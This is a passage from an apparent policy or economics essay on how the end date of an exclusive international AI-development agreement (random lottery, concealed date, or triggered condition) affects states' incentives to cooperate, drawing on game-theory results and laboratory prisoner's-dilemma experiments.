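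Players might not care about gains that small. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes an *epsilon equilibrium*, in which no player can gain more than some small amount by changing strategy alone. In a long game of known length, cooperating in all but the last few rounds meets this weaker standard. The same idea appears in *how do we really escape prisoners dilemmas*, a post on the forum LessWrong about how cooperation might evolve. The poster concedes in a reply that if the chance of another round stays high and then drops suddenly to zero at a remote limit, hardly anyone reaches the limit, so defectors would not displace cooperators.

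However, evolution works on averages over many pairs of players, while an exclusive arrangement would be played only once. In the thirty-year version, the expected number of remaining years falls below two in year 28, which the agreement has only a 6 percent chance of reaching. A government that did reach it would face the full temptation to defect, even if that had seemed unlikely at the start. Still, the agreement would unravel completely only if each side followed the reasoning back through almost three decades and trusted the other to do the same, which seems much less plausible than defection in the last few years. A remote limit is probably tolerable in practice, but a ten-year limit loses a good part of the lottery's intended benefit.

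### Carroll against Becker and Cudd

Philosophers have argued over whether games of uncertain length escape backward induction. Carroll (1987), in *Indefinite terminating points and the iterated prisoner's dilemma*, modeled games that are certain to be finite but whose length is indefinite, and concluded that cooperative equilibria do not emerge in them. Since people and states only play finite games, he took this to cast doubt on the importance of the cooperative equilibria that writers such as Michael Taylor and Robert Axelrod had found in infinitely repeated games.

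Becker and Cudd (1990), in *Indefinitely repeated games*, replied that the conclusion comes from the model. They argued that games that are finite but indefinite in Carroll's sense reduce to finitely repeated games, so it is no surprise that cooperation unravels. They proposed modeling indefinite games with continuation probabilities instead. Carroll answered them in *The indefinitely iterated prisoner's dilemma* (1993).

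Much of the disagreement concerns two meanings of "finite". If the draw from the urn is repeated every year without limit, the agreement will end with probability 1, but there is no year by which it is certain to have ended. A lottery over years 1 to 10 is finite in a stronger sense, because the agreement is certain to end by year 10. Carroll's argument, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy presents it, requires a latest possible end date that is common knowledge.

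The drafters of a treaty choose which model applies to it, whereas the right model for a shopkeeper and his customer is open to reasonable dispute. If the treaty ends "no later than" a given year, Carroll is right. If it provides only for a draw every year, cooperation can be an equilibrium when the odds are good enough, as Becker and Cudd's approach implies. A cautious "no later than" clause added late in the negotiations, perhaps to reassure a parliament, could therefore change the game more than a large change in the odds would.

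### Who draws, and who obeys

A random end date works only if members trust the draw. A single government could rig it, and the staff of the joint project would have an obvious interest in keeping the agreement going. The members can guard against this by producing the random number together. Each seals a digit from 0 to 9 in an envelope. When all the envelopes are in, a custodian opens them in public and adds up the digits, and the agreement ends if the last digit of the sum is 0. As long as one member picks its digit at random and keeps it secret, every last digit is equally likely, whatever the others do. The members should not open their own envelopes in turn, since the last one could work out the result and refuse to open its envelope. The draw also has to take place at the moment the agreement would end. If officials learn the result earlier, they know the end date before others do,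 and if everyone learns it earlier, the members again know which period is the last.

Careful procedure can mostly prevent rigging. Obedience is harder to secure, as auctions show. In a candle auction, a common form of sale in seventeenth-century England, bidding stayed open until a short candle burned out, and the last bid won. When the closing time is fixed, a bidder does well to wait until the final second, when nobody can respond, but a bidder who waits in a candle auction may be too late. Some stock exchanges still end their closing auctions at a random moment within a short window, for much the same reason. This works only if bidders can't predict the end. Samuel Pepys wrote in his diary in 1662 that one man at a sale of old ships was good at making the last bid because he had noticed that the smoke sank just before the flame went out.

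An auctioneer can commit to a random close because the highest bidder benefits from it at once and will complain or sue if bidding resumes. Courts can hear the complaint, and an auctioneer who ignored the candle would lose customers at the next sale. The bidders cannot change the rules by agreeing among themselves, whereas the parties to a treaty can amend or replace it whenever they all agree. If they all still want the treaty after the black ball comes up, none of them has any reason to insist on the result. In the running example with a 10 percent lottery, a fresh agreement on the same terms would be worth 10 to each member, and obeying the draw would be worth nothing.

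The prospect of renewal strengthens deterrence, provided members expect to renew only with partners that have complied. If they expect to renew the agreement half the time when the lottery ends it, the effective hazard rate falls from 10 percent to 5. The expected lifetime doubles to 20 years, and restraint can withstand a defection payoff of 20 instead of 10. But it also makes the promise that the agreement is temporary less credible. If renewal were practically certain, the lottery would be a formality and the monopoly would in effect be permanent, so states that joined because it would end would have been misled.

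Expected renewal can sustain restraint even when an agreement has a latest possible end date, because the last year may not be the last. Suppose members sign a fixed term of ten years, and everyone who has complied sees a chance r that they will renew it for another ten, with the same chance each time after that. In year 10, a member can expect 10r/(1 − r) further years. If r is one in six, that is two years, which in the running example is enough to sustain restraint through the final year. With a defection payoff of 10, the chance would have to be about 47 percent. A fixed term with uncertain renewal is therefore a kind of lottery, and a far more familiar one than drawing from an urn. Its drawback is that the odds depend on politics, so members may revise them to zero as the last year approaches, whereas the treaty fixes the odds of an urn.

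Willingness to renegotiate weakens deterrence if it extends to cheats. As with a successor agreement, the injured member may prefer to forgive. Let f be the chance that a defector can persuade its partner to resume mutual restraint the following year. Defecting then forfeits, on average, only a share 1 − f of the expected further years of restraint. With a 10 percent lottery and a breakaway gain of two years, deterrence still holds if the chance of forgiveness is no more than 78 percent. With a defection payoff of 10, it fails if there is any chance of forgiveness. The members could try to treat the two cases differently in the text, for example by allowing a quick renewal after a draw and requiring a long wait after a breach, but they could amend that clause as well.

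Members may also disagree about whether to continue. If the state closest to the frontier has come to prefer racing alone, it can insist that the agreement end when the black ball is drawn, or demand concessions for renewing it. It is supposed to stay after a white ball, but the draw does not force it to. The real hazard rate therefore includes the chance that a member leaves or that the agreement collapses for political reasons. If that chance is 10 percent a year, a 10 percent lottery brings the total to 19 percent, and the largest defection payoff at which members still hold back falls from 10 to a little over 5.

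So a random end date strengthens an agreement only if the alternative is a fixed, known one. Compared with having no end date, it can only shorten the future cooperation that members would lose by defecting. Negotiators would have a reason to choose it if they needed the agreement to end at some point, could not accept a known date, and had found no suitable event to trigger the end.

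## Concealed end dates

A concealed end date has already been set, so it has to be kept secret, whereas a lottery leaves no secret to protect. The effect of a concealed date depends on who knows it and on what the members believe about each other's knowledge. Possibly none of the members knows the date, or each has private information about it. They may also all know the date without its being common knowledge, because some are unsure what the others know.

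### If no member knows the date

Suppose the negotiators' lawyers have sealed the agreement's end date and told nobody. Each member then has only its own beliefs about when the agreement will end. If a member believes there is a 10 percent chance of it ending each year, it has the same reason to restrain itself as it would if a lottery with those odds decided the end date.

Governments can see a lottery's odds, but not each other's guesses about a concealed end date. *The Impact of the Termination Rule in Cooperation Experiments* (Normann and Wallace, 2004) points out the same problem with experiments that withhold the length of the game. The experimenter cannot control what the players expect, so theory can't be used to determine whether permanent defection is the only equilibrium. Governments may also guess differently. One that puts the hazard rate at 40 percent will defect, since that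 is above the one-third threshold. A government that puts it at 10 percent has to consider how likely its partner is to have guessed above the threshold. *Cooperation under Incomplete Information on the Discount Factors* (2014) analyzes a similar problem, in which players do not know how much their partners value the future, and works out which beliefs about each other allow trigger strategies to succeed.

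An annual lottery is usually a better way to keep every member from knowing the end date, because members know the odds and no date exists in advance for anyone to steal. Concealment makes more sense if there is a reason to choose a particular date, such as engineers expecting the joint project to take seven years, or if some body needs to know the date in advance to prepare. In either case, someone knows the date, so it could be stolen.

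Here too, backward induction becomes possible again if everyone knows the latest possible end date. However, Bruttel, Felgendreher and colleagues (2019) note in *Strategic ignorance in repeated prisoners' dilemma experiments* that private information about such a limit may not be enough to restore it.

### Why doubt about a partner's knowledge stops the induction

Suppose the arrangement ends after year 10 and one member, A, has found out. A will defect in year 10. If the date were public, A would also defect in year 9, because its partner B would defect in year 10 whatever A did. But if B does not know that year 10 is the last, B will restrain itself that year as long as A has not already defected. Restraint in year 9 lowers A's payoff by 2 that year, but raises it by 3 in year 10 if B still doesn't know. A will therefore restrain itself in year 9 if it believes there is at least a two-thirds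 chance that B won't have found out.

A reasons the same way if B has secretly learned the date. Both members then know that year 10 is the last and will defect in it, but both may restrain themselves in year 9 because each hopes to exploit the other in year 10. Backward induction requires A to be sure what B will do in the last year, and A cannot be sure without knowing what B knows.

Each further link of knowledge about knowledge removes roughly one more year of cooperation, so doubts further along the chain protect fewer years. Suppose A knows that B knows the date, but thinks B is probably unaware that A knows it. A expects B to defect in year 10, so A defects in year 9. But A also expects B to cooperate in year 9, in the hope of exploiting A in year 10, so it is worthwhile for A to cooperate in year 8.

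Neyman (1999), in *Cooperation in repeated games*, proved how little doubt can be enough. An exponentially small departure from common knowledge of T, the number of rounds, already permits cooperation in the repeated prisoner's dilemma. The departure is small in several senses at once:

- The players always know T to within a fixed margin of K rounds either way.
- With probability 1 − ε, where ε is a small number, they know T exactly, and this knowledge is mutual to order εT. That is, everyone knows that everyone knows it, and so on for εT links.
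- T itself deviates from its expected value by an exponentially small amount, so to an outsider the game has practically a fixed length.

In a game of 1,000 rounds with an ε of 1 percent, the players would know the exact length 99 percent of the time. The chain of mutual knowledge would be ten links long, but backward induction to the first round requires nearly a thousand links. A working-paper version, *Cooperation in the Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, narrows the margin to one round either way, but uses a weaker equilibrium that does not require every threat to be credible.

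The theorem shows that cooperation is possible but does not show that it is likely. With such a departure, a subgame-perfect equilibrium can approximate *any* feasible outcome that gives each player at least what it could secure alone. Those outcomes include permanent defection and arrangements in which one member gets most of the benefit. In *Time to Defect*, Bruttel, Güth and Kamecke (2007) found the same ambiguity in a game with private signals about its length, where both mutual defection and cooperation until each player's perceived last round are equilibria.

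### If each member knows its own last date

In *Private Information about the Game Horizon* (Salmi, 2024), the players have more definite knowledge: each privately learns, before the game begins, the date on which it will leave. The game ends for both when the first one leaves. A government might know, for instance, that its coalition partners will force it out of the arrangement in year 6. Negotiators could also create this situation deliberately by privately giving each member its own exit date. The payoffs have the same structure as in the running example, with R = 3 and P = 2.

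Let δ be the annual chance that a given member's date has not yet come. If the two dates are independent, the agreement continues with probability δ². Each member follows a trigger strategy until its own last year and defects then. Its hardest decision comes one year earlier. Restraint costs it P and brings it R the next year, but only if its partner's date falls neither this year nor next, which has probability δ². So the strategy works if

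δ² ≥ P/R

In the running example, δ² must be at least two thirds, so δ must be at least about 0.82. Each member can therefore have up to an 18 percent chance of leaving each year. The agreement's overall hazard rate can be as high as one third, the same as under a public lottery.

Private knowledge of end dates can even raise the hazard rate an agreement can withstand when the temptation to defect is strong. If a lone defector gets 10 instead of 3, that rate is about 16 percent, compared with 10 percent under a lottery. A member that knows its own date has a reason to wait, because it expects to collect 10 in its final year.

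The drawback is that a departing member always defects at the end, because it knows the year is its last. This hardly matters in a long partnership between two lawyers, but it could matter a great deal if a one-year lead in AI were decisive.

Two dates from the same treaty or political crisis are also unlikely to be independent. Salmi models this by assuming that the dates coincide with probability α and are otherwise independent. The simple trigger strategies can then work only if α is below (R − P)/(R + P). This limit is one fifth in the running example, and even this limit applies only as the hazard rate approaches zero.

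The limit is low because a partner's continued presence is evidence that the dates coincide. If the dates are independent, the partner will have left first about half the time, whereas if they coincide, it will always still be there. A member that initially sees a one-in-five chance that the dates coincide will therefore raise its estimate to one in three by the year before its last. That leaves a two-thirds chance that its partner stays on, which is just enough to justify one more year of restraint.

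Above the limit, cooperation requires *mixed strategies*, in which players choose at random with set probabilities. Each member restrains itself until a fixed number of periods before its own date, and from then on defects with some probability. The longer a partner keeps restraining itself during this phase, the less likely it seems that its date is about to arrive, so the suspicion that the dates coincide falls instead of rising. Under Salmi's formulas, with the running example's payoffs, this final phase lasts 4 periods if α is 50 percent, 14 if it is 90 percent and 26 if it is 99 percent. The phase does not get longer as the agreement's expected lifetime grows, so for any α below 1, the average payoff approaches that of full cooperation as the hazard rate goes to zero.

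In this model, as in the one by Kreps and colleagues, good behavior near the end changes what the partner believes. But this model rules out committed reciprocators. All players are selfish, and cooperation would unravel if the end dates became public.

As with reputation, ten annual rounds are too few for the longer phases, but with monthly rounds a phase of 14 periods would last just over a year.

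### Who keeps the secret

A custodian has to choose the concealed date, store it and announce it when it arrives. To prevent the custodian from changing the date later, members can have it combine the date with a long random number and publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the result on the day of signature. Without the random number, a member could find the date by trying every date in the calendar. With it, nobody can work back from the fingerprint to the date, but once the custodian reveals the date and the number, anyone can check that they match the fingerprint. This does not stop the custodian from leaking the date to a friend or giving in to pressure from its host government.

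The usual reason to tell anyone the end date is to let them prepare for it, but their preparations can reveal it. If the joint project's managers know the date, they will avoid leases and employment contracts that run past it, and an attentive outsider can infer the date from those contracts. Keeping the date from the managers avoids this problem but leaves them unable to prepare.

Members have good reason to spy for early information about a concealed end date. *Three steps ahead* (Heller, 2015) models players who choose how many rounds in advance they will privately learn when the game ends, and who may see how far ahead their partner looks. Heller was mainly interested in limited human foresight, but notes that the model also fits players who decide how much effort to spend detecting early signs of the end. If players can almost always see each other's foresight, they enter an arms race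 to learn of the end earlier and defect earlier.

If players can only sometimes see how early a partner learns of the end, a stable mixture is possible in which some learn one round ahead and others three, and cooperation lasts until the final few rounds. The players who learn late survive because a partner that recognizes their ignorance will cooperate for an extra round. This offers limited reassurance for an exclusive arrangement, because Heller's conditions require the benefit of mutual cooperation in each round to be more than one and a half times the immediate gain from defecting, and in the running example it is only half that gain. Permanent defection is also stable in the model.

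A government might still benefit if it could prove to others that it doesn't know the end date. Refusing to look at the date is weak proof. Bruttel and colleagues observe that refusing is an ambiguous sign of goodwill, because a player that plans never to cooperate has no use for the date either.

### What a leak does

Suppose one member steals the end date without anyone suspecting. Its best plan is to comply until the final year and then defect, which gives it a payoff of 3 instead of 1 and leaves its partner with −2. It has no reason to defect earlier, however large the payoff from defecting, unless that payoff is shrinking.

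If the partner knows about the theft but not the date, it expects to be cheated in the last year, whenever that is. It still does better to restrain itself until then, but only if it estimates the hazard rate at 18 percent or less, rather than 33 percent or less.

A public leak does more damage. Once a newspaper prints the date, every member knows that the others have seen it, and the induction can run from the last year back to the day of publication. From then on, the members are no worse off than if the treaty had named the date from the start. A leak to a single member can be worse for the others, because if the date were public, they could also defect in the last year and get 0 instead of −2.

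Defenders of concealment can reply that many leaks fall between these cases, and that a partly leaked secret may still deter defection. Salmi analyzes this too, in a version with one common end date that each member has independently learned with probability α. If α is at most one third, trigger strategies still work and only the last year is at risk, because an informed member sees at least a two-thirds chance that its partner doesn't know the date. An uninformed member needs a slightly lower hazard rate to cooperate, since its partner may cheat it in the last year. When α is one third, the rate must be below about 27 percent.

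With a higher α, informed members have to randomize again. Suppose the agreement ends in year 10 and each member has a 50 percent chance of knowing this. In equilibrium, an informed member restrains itself through year 7, then does so with probability one half in year 8 and, if nobody has defected, with probability two thirds in year 9. It defects in year 10. If a partner restrains itself in year 8, the chance that it is ignorant of the date rises from one half to two thirds, which is exactly enough to make restraint in year 9 worthwhile. If both members know the date, however, the chance that at least one of them defects in year 8 is three in four.

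This supports the reply when a leak reaches only some members, or when members merely suspect one. The support is much weaker once nearly everyone knows the end date. If α is 90 percent, the randomizing phase lasts ten periods, and in Salmi's equilibrium an informed member of a ten-year agreement defects from the first year. Governments don't usually decide at random, but a partner that cannot observe a foreign cabinet's deliberations faces much the same uncertainty.

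Salmi also warns that the result may fail if the players learn each other's dates by waiting. Players seem to cooperate until late in the game only if each one, even near its own end date, still sees a real chance that its partner will continue. Treaty members are likely to stop seeing that chance over time, because more officials have to learn the date as it approaches and allied governments share what they know. Salmi suggests that an organization planning to dissolve a team should inform its workers privately, because a public announcement harms cooperation more. A treaty secretariat could also send private notices, but any government that received one would probably assume that its partners had too.

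Concealed end dates are also vulnerable to rumors, apart from any objection parliaments might have to ratifying a term they are not allowed to know. If members widely believe a false date, they will defect ahead of it just as they would ahead of the true one. The custodian cannot safely correct them, because if it denied every false date, members could eventually infer the real one from its silence. Under an annual lottery, officials can truthfully answer any rumor by saying that nobody has drawn the date yet.

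## What experiments on ending rules have found

Members can restrain themselves until an agreement ends if it is likely enough to continue or if its end date is well hidden. But permanent defection is also an equilibrium, and theory does not settle which to expect, so economists have run experiments. In most of them, students play repeated prisoner's dilemmas for small sums of money, and the games end on a fixed round, at random, or on a round that some players don't know.

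### How people behave when they know the last round

In 1986 Reinhard Selten and Rolf Stoecker reported on 35 subjects who each played 25 ten-round games. The subjects cooperated often early in a game and less toward its end. As they gained experience, the final stretch of mutual defection started earlier, which suggests they were slowly learning backward induction. In Andreoni and Miller's experiment, however, the first defection came later with experience.

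Embrey, Fréchette and Yuksel (2017), in *Cooperation in the Finitely Repeated Prisoner's Dilemma*, offer an explanation for the conflict. They reanalyzed data from five earlier experiments, with 340 subjects, and ran a new one at New York University in which students played up to 30 games of four or eight rounds. Beginners tend to switch back and forth between cooperation and defection. With practice they settle on a simpler plan of cooperating until a chosen round, or until the partner defects, and defecting from then on. Learning this plan eliminates stray early defections, so the average first defection can come later even if nobody has become more cooperative. Once they have learned it, the first defection moves earlier in every data set, as backward induction suggests.

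This unraveling is slow. In eight-round games with a mild temptation, first-round cooperation rose to nearly 90 percent and had not started to fall after 30 games. Across the eight-round games, cooperation collapsed after about six rounds in early games and after four or five rounds in later ones.

Embrey and colleagues also tested the popular idea that people cooperate more in longer games because they cannot reason back from the end through so many rounds. They compared an eight-round game with a strong temptation to defect and a four-round game with a weak one. In both, a student can expect to earn more from a trigger strategy than from always defecting only if she thinks her partner is at least about 40 percent likely to use one too. Students cooperated in the first round about equally often in both games. So a longer game seems to encourage cooperation mainly by making it more valuable.

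For the ten-year agreement in the running example, the same calculation gives 22 percent, as it does for a lottery with a hazard rate of 10 percent. If only this belief mattered, a random end date would do no better at the start than a fixed one with the same expected length.

### Random ends against fixed ends of the same length

Dal Bó (2005), in *Cooperation under the Shadow of the Future*, compared games with random and fixed endings, using 390 students at the University of California, Los Angeles. In half of the sessions, a student publicly rolled a four-sided die after each round to decide whether the game would continue, with a probability of 1/2 or 3/4. In the other half, games lasted two or four rounds, matching the expected lengths of the random games. Both halves also included one-round games. No two students played more than one game together.

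Leaving out the first three games of each kind, when students were still learning, cooperation in the dice sessions was 9 percent in one-round games, 27 percent at a continuation probability of 1/2 and 38 percent at 3/4. The random games also did better than fixed games of the same expected length:

| Share of students cooperating in | round 1 | round 2 | round 3 | round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
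| random games, four rounds expected | 46% | 41% | 39% | 35% |
| fixed games of four rounds | 35% | 22% | 19% | 11% |

The gap in cooperation between the fixed and random games is widest in round 4, but it already exists in round 1, so students seem to anticipate a known end. The gap also grew with experience. From the first game to the tenth, overall cooperation fell from 32 to 21 percent in the fixed four-round games and rose unevenly from 40 to 46 percent in the random games.

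Dal Bó's payoffs also allow a test of the rule that the breakaway gain, measured in rounds of benefit, must not exceed the number of further rounds a player can expect. At a continuation probability of 1/2, a player can expect one further round. The breakaway gain was worth 0.83 rounds in one version of the game and 1.17 in the other. Both partners cooperated in 19 percent of rounds in the first version but only 3 percent in the second. This is strong support for the rule, given how similar the two games must have looked to the students.

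A random end made cooperation more common, but it remained far from universal. When each round had a 3/4 chance of being followed by another, cooperation was an equilibrium in both versions, yet the two partners both cooperated in only about a quarter of rounds.

An exclusive arrangement would probably have more than two members. *Cooperation in public goods experiments with random and finite stopping rules* (Anderson, Hicks and Turscak, 2024) studied groups of four. Each of the 180 students received five tokens per round and could keep a token for $1 or invest it, which paid every member of the group 50 cents. Some groups played exactly 6 rounds, some played exactly 11, and the rest played until a six-sided die showed a 6. In all three conditions, students at first invested about half their tokens. By the end of the 11-round games, the average investment had fallen to about half a token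 per student, whereas in the random games it stayed near its starting level for most of the game.

If everyone had invested everything, each student would have earned $10 a round, and if nobody had invested anything, $5. Students earned an average of $7.62 in games with a random end, $7.26 in the 6-round games and $6.88 in the 11-round games. They achieved about half of the possible gain from cooperation when the end was random, compared with 45 percent in the 6-round games and 38 percent in the 11-round games. Anderson and colleagues note that two earlier public-goods experiments found no significant overall difference between random and fixed ends, although they too found some evidence of more cooperation in late rounds when the end was random.

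### Why averages can match while endings differ

Normann and Wallace also found no significant difference in average cooperation. In the 2004 version of their study, 80 students in London each played one repeated prisoner's dilemma with a single partner, knowing it would last at least 22 rounds. A quarter of them knew it would end there, and another quarter knew nothing about what would follow. The rest knew the game would continue after round 22 with a fixed probability of either 1/6 or 5/6.

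Over the first 22 rounds, cooperation averaged 42 percent with a known end, 51 percent with an unknown one, and 60 and 61 percent with the two lotteries. These differences could easily be due to chance, because each condition had only ten pairs, and in every condition some pairs cooperated in nearly all rounds and others in fewer than a third. But with a gap of almost 20 points and so small a sample, the results are also poor evidence that the ending rule makes no difference. The evidence on timing is clearer. Cooperation fell significantly in the last three rounds when students knew the end, and there was no comparable drop in the other conditions.

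A late collapse has little effect on the average cooperation rate in a long game. If cooperation runs at 60 percent for 19 rounds and then falls to 10 percent for the last three, the average is still 53 percent. For most of those 22 rounds, all the students also had plenty of future cooperation to lose by defecting, whatever the ending rule.

But the two lotteries should have produced different behavior. At a continuation probability of 1/6, a student in round 22 can expect an average of only 0.2 more rounds, so theory predicts defection almost as surely as with a known end. The results may have been similar because each student saw only one lottery. Dal Bó's students, who responded strongly to the odds, played under three continuation probabilities and could compare them. Treaty members would be more like the London students in this respect, so the odds might not deter them as intended.

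Average cooperation can also be the same under fixed and random endings because a fixed end increases cooperation early on and reduces it later. In *Time Horizon and Cooperation in Continuous Time* (Bigoni, Casari and colleagues, 2011), 192 students in Bologna each played 23 games on touch screens, where they could change their choice about six times a second. Games either lasted exactly 20 or 60 seconds or ended at random with the same expected length.

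| Share cooperating | on average | at the start | at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 seconds, fixed | 65.5% | 82.5% | 18.1% |
| 60 seconds, random | 66.9% | 75.1% | 64.9% |
| 20 seconds, fixed | 63.3% | 82.6% | 15.8% |
| 20 seconds, random | 52.3% | 65.9% | 46.8% |

In the longer games, average cooperation was almost the same, but more students cooperated at the start when the length was fixed, and far more cooperated at the end when it was random. In the shorter games, a fixed length produced more cooperation overall. Bigoni and colleagues suggest that a fixed length may make it easier for players to settle on the best equilibrium.

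Their students also learned to defect later. In the 60-second games, lasting defection began 5.8 seconds before the end in the first eight games and 3.4 seconds before the end in the last seven. In the slower games that Embrey and colleagues studied, players learned to defect earlier. The difference is probably due to speed, because when a partner can retaliate within a fraction of a second, a surprise defection gains almost nothing and there is little reason to defect first. Continuous monitoring of data centers might have a similar effect on a treaty if a short head start is worth little.

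Which of these columns matters most depends on the agreement. In the laboratory, a defection in the last round does no more damage than one in the first, but in an exclusive arrangement a breach in the last year could do far more damage than an early one, because the AI systems would be more capable by then. Negotiators should therefore give the final rounds more weight than they get in the averages, though a random end that makes members more hesitant in the first years would also do harm.

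### When players don't know the end

Experiments in which an end date exists but is hidden are rarer. In *Strategic ignorance*, Bruttel and colleagues let 384 students in Jena choose whether to learn how long a game would last. They all knew it would last between 7 and 17 rounds. On average, 22 percent declined to find out.

When neither player knew the game's length, the cooperation rate fell only from 33 percent in the next-to-last round to 30 percent in the last, compared with a fall from 38 to 14 percent when both knew. Uninformed pairs also cooperated more in the first round. But after round 4, their cooperation rate fell below that of informed pairs and stayed there, even though the game could not end before round 7. Neither this gap nor the difference in average cooperation or earnings was statistically significant. Bruttel and colleagues think that uncertainty made players anxious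 about being exploited, so some defected preemptively. If governments reacted the same way, concealing the end date would spread the risk of defection over more years instead of removing it.

The study had very few pairs in which neither player knew the game's length, so these results are tentative. The students in these pairs had also chosen not to know and may have been more trusting to begin with, whereas a treaty that hid the end date from everyone would include suspicious members too. The pairs with one informed player are easier to interpret. In the last round, the informed players exploited their partners, as theory predicts a treaty member would if it had stolen a concealed end date.

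In the experiment in *Time to Defect*, by Bruttel and colleagues, each student in a pair received a private signal about the length of the game. One signal was the true number of rounds and the other was five fewer, but neither student knew which one they had. A student with a signal of 10 therefore thought it equally likely that the game would end after round 10 or after round 15. If it continued into round 11, she knew it would end after round 15. Her partner, whose signal was 15, still could not tell whether hers was 10 or 20, so the end was not common knowledge.

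Many students kept cooperating after their signal round had passed. This fits the theory that a player who knows when the game will end can still keep cooperating if she is unsure what her partner knows. But students also cooperate for much of a game whose length is public, so this behavior alone does not show that the private signals caused the cooperation.

### Guessing the last round

Some people seem to look for a likely last round even when the chance of the game ending is the same in every round. In *Facing the Grim Truth*, the 100 students who played against a trigger-strategy robot understood the random ending rule fairly well. In the first round, 76 percent cooperated when the continuation probability was 0.7, and fewer than 10 percent when it was 0.1. But many who started by cooperating defected a few rounds later, although the odds had not changed and the robot was certain to keep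 cooperating as long as they did.

Fear of the partner cannot explain why these students defected. *Facing the Grim Truth* suggests that they may have been "sniping", or defecting in the round they guessed would be the last. Students who scored higher on a test of reflective thinking were more likely to do this. Another common mistake was cooperating after having defected, which could only lose them money against this robot. About half of the students did so at least once.

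In the public-goods experiment, investment in the random games dipped in round 5, then recovered in the groups that continued. The continuation probability was 5/6, which gives an average of six rounds, and Anderson and colleagues think students may have expected about that many and tried to stop investing just before the end. The dip could also be chance, because there were 15 groups at the start and fewer after each roll of the die.

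Cooperation can fall for reasons other than players guessing when the game will end. In Dal Bó's games where each round had a 3/4 chance of being followed by another, cooperation fell from 46 percent in round 1 to 25 percent in round 7, then recovered somewhat. He attributes the decline partly to students punishing earlier defections, and the recovery to some of these punishments ending.

People may also underestimate how long a game with a random end will last. When Dal Bó asked subjects in an additional experiment to estimate the length of such a game, 93 percent gave the correct number or a lower one. A government that underestimated how long an agreement would last would be more tempted to defect.

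Longer games do not necessarily reduce defection. Fréchette and Yuksel (2016) compared several ways of creating an indefinite end in the laboratory and estimated that players defected more and used the trigger strategy less when they expected longer interactions, even at the same discount rate. So two random ending rules that are equivalent in theory might not work equally well in practice.

If a treaty has a 10 percent chance of ending at each annual draw, ministers may come to think of year 10 as the due date and start preparing to leave in year 8 or 9. Officials could announce after each draw that the expected remaining lifetime is unchanged. That might correct ministers' own misunderstanding, but it would not reassure a member that expects its partners to misunderstand.

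### From students to states

Cooperation tends to drop just before an end that everyone knows, and this is the result that carries over best to other settings. It appears in two-person and group games, in slow and very fast play, and even when defecting gains very little. In one of Dal Bó's games, a student whose partner defected gained 12.5 cents by defecting too. The level of cooperation carries over less well. Students who earn about $19 for an hour's work risk little by being generous or experimenting, while a government that saw a chance of a decisive lead in AI would have much more reason to take it. The temptation to leave an exclusive arrangement would also probably grow over time, whereas the payoffs in these games stay the same from round to round, unlike those in Andreoni and Samuelson's experiment.

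Students in these experiments also got far more practice than governments would. Much of their learning took place over ten to thirty complete games, while states would go through an exclusive arrangement only once, with perhaps one major decision a year. The experiments by Normann and Wallace and by Anderson and colleagues are closer to this, because each student played a single game. Their results differ on whether random ends raise average cooperation, but in both, cooperation fell toward a known end and not comparably toward a random one. Slow learning slightly favors a fixed date, since cooperation would take longer to unravel by trial and error than any treaty lasts. But governments can employ people who already understand backward induction.

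Some features of the experiments make known end dates look worse than they might be between states. Several experiments matched participants so that partners would never meet again, which removed any reason to protect the relationship after the last round. States would have at least some reason to do so.

Other features of these experiments probably make cooperation look easier. A player in these prisoner's dilemmas sees her partner's move almost at once, and she cannot secretly do anything in round 6 to make defection in round 10 more profitable. The experiments therefore measure only open breach. They cannot show whether a random or concealed end date would stop a member from stockpiling chips while it obeyed the rules, or would make it start sooner.

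Students also could not renegotiate the ending, either by agreeing to play on after the die ended a game or by voting to stop while it kept the game going. According to Normann and Wallace, Selten and two co-authors objected in 1997 that laboratories cannot reproduce an endless game because subjects know that the experimenter will have to stop at some point. The public-goods experiment ran into this problem when three groups were still playing after ten or eleven rounds and time was running out. Anderson and colleagues announced that from then on the game would continue only if the die showed a 1, which cut the continuation probability from five in six to one in six. Treaty members could also change the odds by amendment, and a government deciding whether to trust the published odds would have to allow for that.

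## End dates triggered by a condition

A lottery may end an exclusive arrangement in a year when its members still badly need it, or continue it long after they have solved the problem that led them to sign. A well-chosen condition avoids both outcomes, but it makes the end date somewhat less uncertain, because members can see when the condition is close to being met and can often hasten or delay it.

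### What the agreement waits for

Proposals for AI agreements contain four main kinds of condition:

- A *capability trigger* ends the agreement when AI reaches a stated level, for example when the joint project has built AGI.
- A *safety trigger* ends it when someone judges that developers can go further without undue risk.
- A *successor trigger* ends it when a new body or treaty is ready to take over.
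- A *deferred trigger* leaves the condition open at first. The restrictions apply from the start, and the members work out later what will end them.

The choice of trigger affects how tempting late defection is and how much harm it does. A capability trigger ends the agreement just as AI systems become most powerful, when a member would probably gain the most from defecting alone. With a safety trigger, a rival's systems should be less dangerous by the time the agreement ends. In the running example, this reduces R, the benefit a member gets from its partner's restraint. If R drops from 3 to 2, a member that defects in the last year deprives its partner of 2 instead of 3. But the defector still gains 2 by dropping its own restraint, so even a good safety trigger makes late defection less harmful but no less tempting.

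A successor trigger can weaken the temptation itself if the successor excludes members that have cheated and is worth more than 2 to each member. In proposals for a general limit on frontier AI, the successor is often a joint global project, and Finke lists creating one as a possible condition for relaxing the limit. An exclusive arrangement starts with a joint project, so its successor would have to be something else, such as a permanent organization with a broader membership.

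Drafters must also decide whether the agreement ends on the day the event occurs or after a countdown. A countdown gives members time to adapt and negotiate, but it also gives them a known last day, so backward induction can run from that day back to the start of the countdown. An immediate end avoids this problem unless members can see the event coming, which gives them an unofficial countdown.

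### Foreseeable ends and surprise warnings

Unlike the odds of a lottery, which a treaty can state, the odds that a condition will be met have to be forecast, and members revise their forecasts as evidence comes in. Whether cooperation survives depends largely on how much members can foresee at the start.

Suppose everyone knows that the trigger has a 10 percent chance of occurring in each of the first five years and a 40 percent chance in every year after that. No year is certain to be the last. In year 1, a member can expect 4.6 further years of the agreement, more than twice the breakaway gain of two years. But from year 6 on, it can expect only 1.5 further years, so both members defect then and, by backward induction, in every earlier year too.

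This is the unraveling without a last round that Becker and Cudd described. It happens whenever the members have common knowledge of a year from which the hazard rate will stay above one third. A brief spike in the hazard rate does much less damage. Suppose an expert panel meets once, in year 6, to decide whether to end the agreement, and the hazard rate is 10 percent in every other year. Restraint would still be worthwhile even if the panel had as much as an 80 percent chance of ending the agreement. If the agreement survived the meeting, the members could expect it to last ten more years, so a one in five chance of survival is worth two expected years.

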